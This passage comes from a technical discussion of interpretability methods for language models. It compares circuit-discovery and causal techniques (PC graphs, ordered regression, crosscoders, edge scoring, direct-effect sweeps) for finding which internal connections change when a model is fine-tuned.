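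The experimenters used circuits from four discovery methods on four tasks in pretrained language models. Depending on the method, the more faithful circuit gave worse answers in 13.2 to 24.4% of pairs. The loss in accuracy was usually small, averaging under two percentage points in these pairs, or fewer than two of the 100 test prompts. Some of the reversals may therefore reflect the difference between matching a whole probability distribution and matching its top answer. When the experimenters replaced activations outside the circuit with zeros instead of values from other prompts, the more faithful circuit gave worse answers in roughly 40% of pairs, and for one method the average loss was almost 12 points.

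Geng and colleagues attribute the reversals partly to *context distortion*, in which the units in a circuit receive altered inputs that one circuit may tolerate better than another. They selected 100 persistent reversals and restored some of the original signals from outside the circuits. In 96 cases, faithfulness then favoured the better circuit, on new prompts as well. The search could try up to 50 sets of signals per case, so a useful control would test how often the same search overturns correct rankings. When checkpoints are compared, context distortion means that fine-tuning may change which circuit scores best by altering units outside the circuits.

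### Comparing the methods

Interventions can be done without a task. An experimenter can change one unit's output and let the change alter each later unit's output, while preventing those alterations from spreading. This measures the unit's direct effect on every later unit at once. For the 156 heads and MLP blocks of a twelve-layer transformer, it takes about 156 extra passes per prompt, or 31,200 for 100 prompts in both checkpoints. The table includes this *direct-effect sweep*.

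| Method | What it locates | Needs a chosen task? | Main cost | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting PC graphs | Edges that appear or disappear | No | Many tests on each checkpoint | Faithfulness, noise in each unit, no hidden common causes |
| Ordered regression | Edges and the size of each change | No | One regression per unit and checkpoint | Linear effects, no hidden common causes |
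| Crosscoder | Features at one layer | No | Training a dictionary (200 million tokens for Delta-Crosscoder) | A dictionary that captures the change |
| Average activation difference | One direction at one layer | No | Five tokens from each of 10,000 texts | A shift that also appears on unrelated text |
| Edge scoring | Edges that affect the task | Yes | A few passes per prompt pair | Suitable corrupted prompts, accurate gradients |
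| Diff Mining | Tokens, but nothing internal | No | One pass per text and checkpoint | A change that shows in the logits |
| Direct-effect sweep | Edges and the size of each change | No | One pass per unit and prompt | Activations that stay close to natural ones |

For a model of this size, the sweep is the best way to find changed edges. It does not require faithfulness or linearity, and unrecorded common causes do not affect it because the experimenter sets the unit's value independently of them. Its main weakness is that the changed values may be ones the model would not normally produce. Using values from other prompts and making small changes should reduce that risk, but neither removes it.

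### Nominating edges before choosing a task

Independence tests are more useful when there are too many units for a sweep. In a layer with 32,768 features, as in Yin and colleagues' analysis of GPT-2 Small, changing each feature on 100 prompts would take 3.3 million passes per checkpoint. Recording all the features on 10,000 prompts takes only 10,000 passes. An experimenter could save passes by changing only the features that are active on each prompt, but rare features would still require many prompts.

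An analyst could use the recordings to shortlist edges whose strength seems to have changed, then test only those edges with interventions. Edge scoring is hard to use for shortlisting because it requires a task with clean and corrupted prompts, and an analyst looking for unexpected effects of fine-tuning does not yet know which task to choose. It also gives a low score to a changed connection that has little effect on the chosen output. Crosscoders do not need a task either, but they identify candidate features and do not show which connections changed.

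False alarms do much less harm in a shortlist than in a final answer. In the earlier calculation, subtracting PC graphs listed about 470 false changes along with 50 real ones, but testing those 520 pairs by intervention is still much less work than testing all 12,090. Missing edges are a more serious problem because later interventions would never examine them. Ordered regression is therefore a better way to choose pairs for testing where it is feasible. It also detects changes in strength, and the roughly 113 false alarms expected from a test at the 1% level would be few enough to check.

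If regression shows a changed edge but an intervention shows the same direct effect in both checkpoints, the likely explanations are a hidden common cause or a nonlinear unit whose inputs have shifted. If only the intervention shows a change, the prompts may never vary the unit enough to reveal it, or the intervention may have activated a pathway that natural activations never use. Repeating the intervention with smaller changes, on prompts where the unit already takes similar values, would help distinguish the last two explanations.
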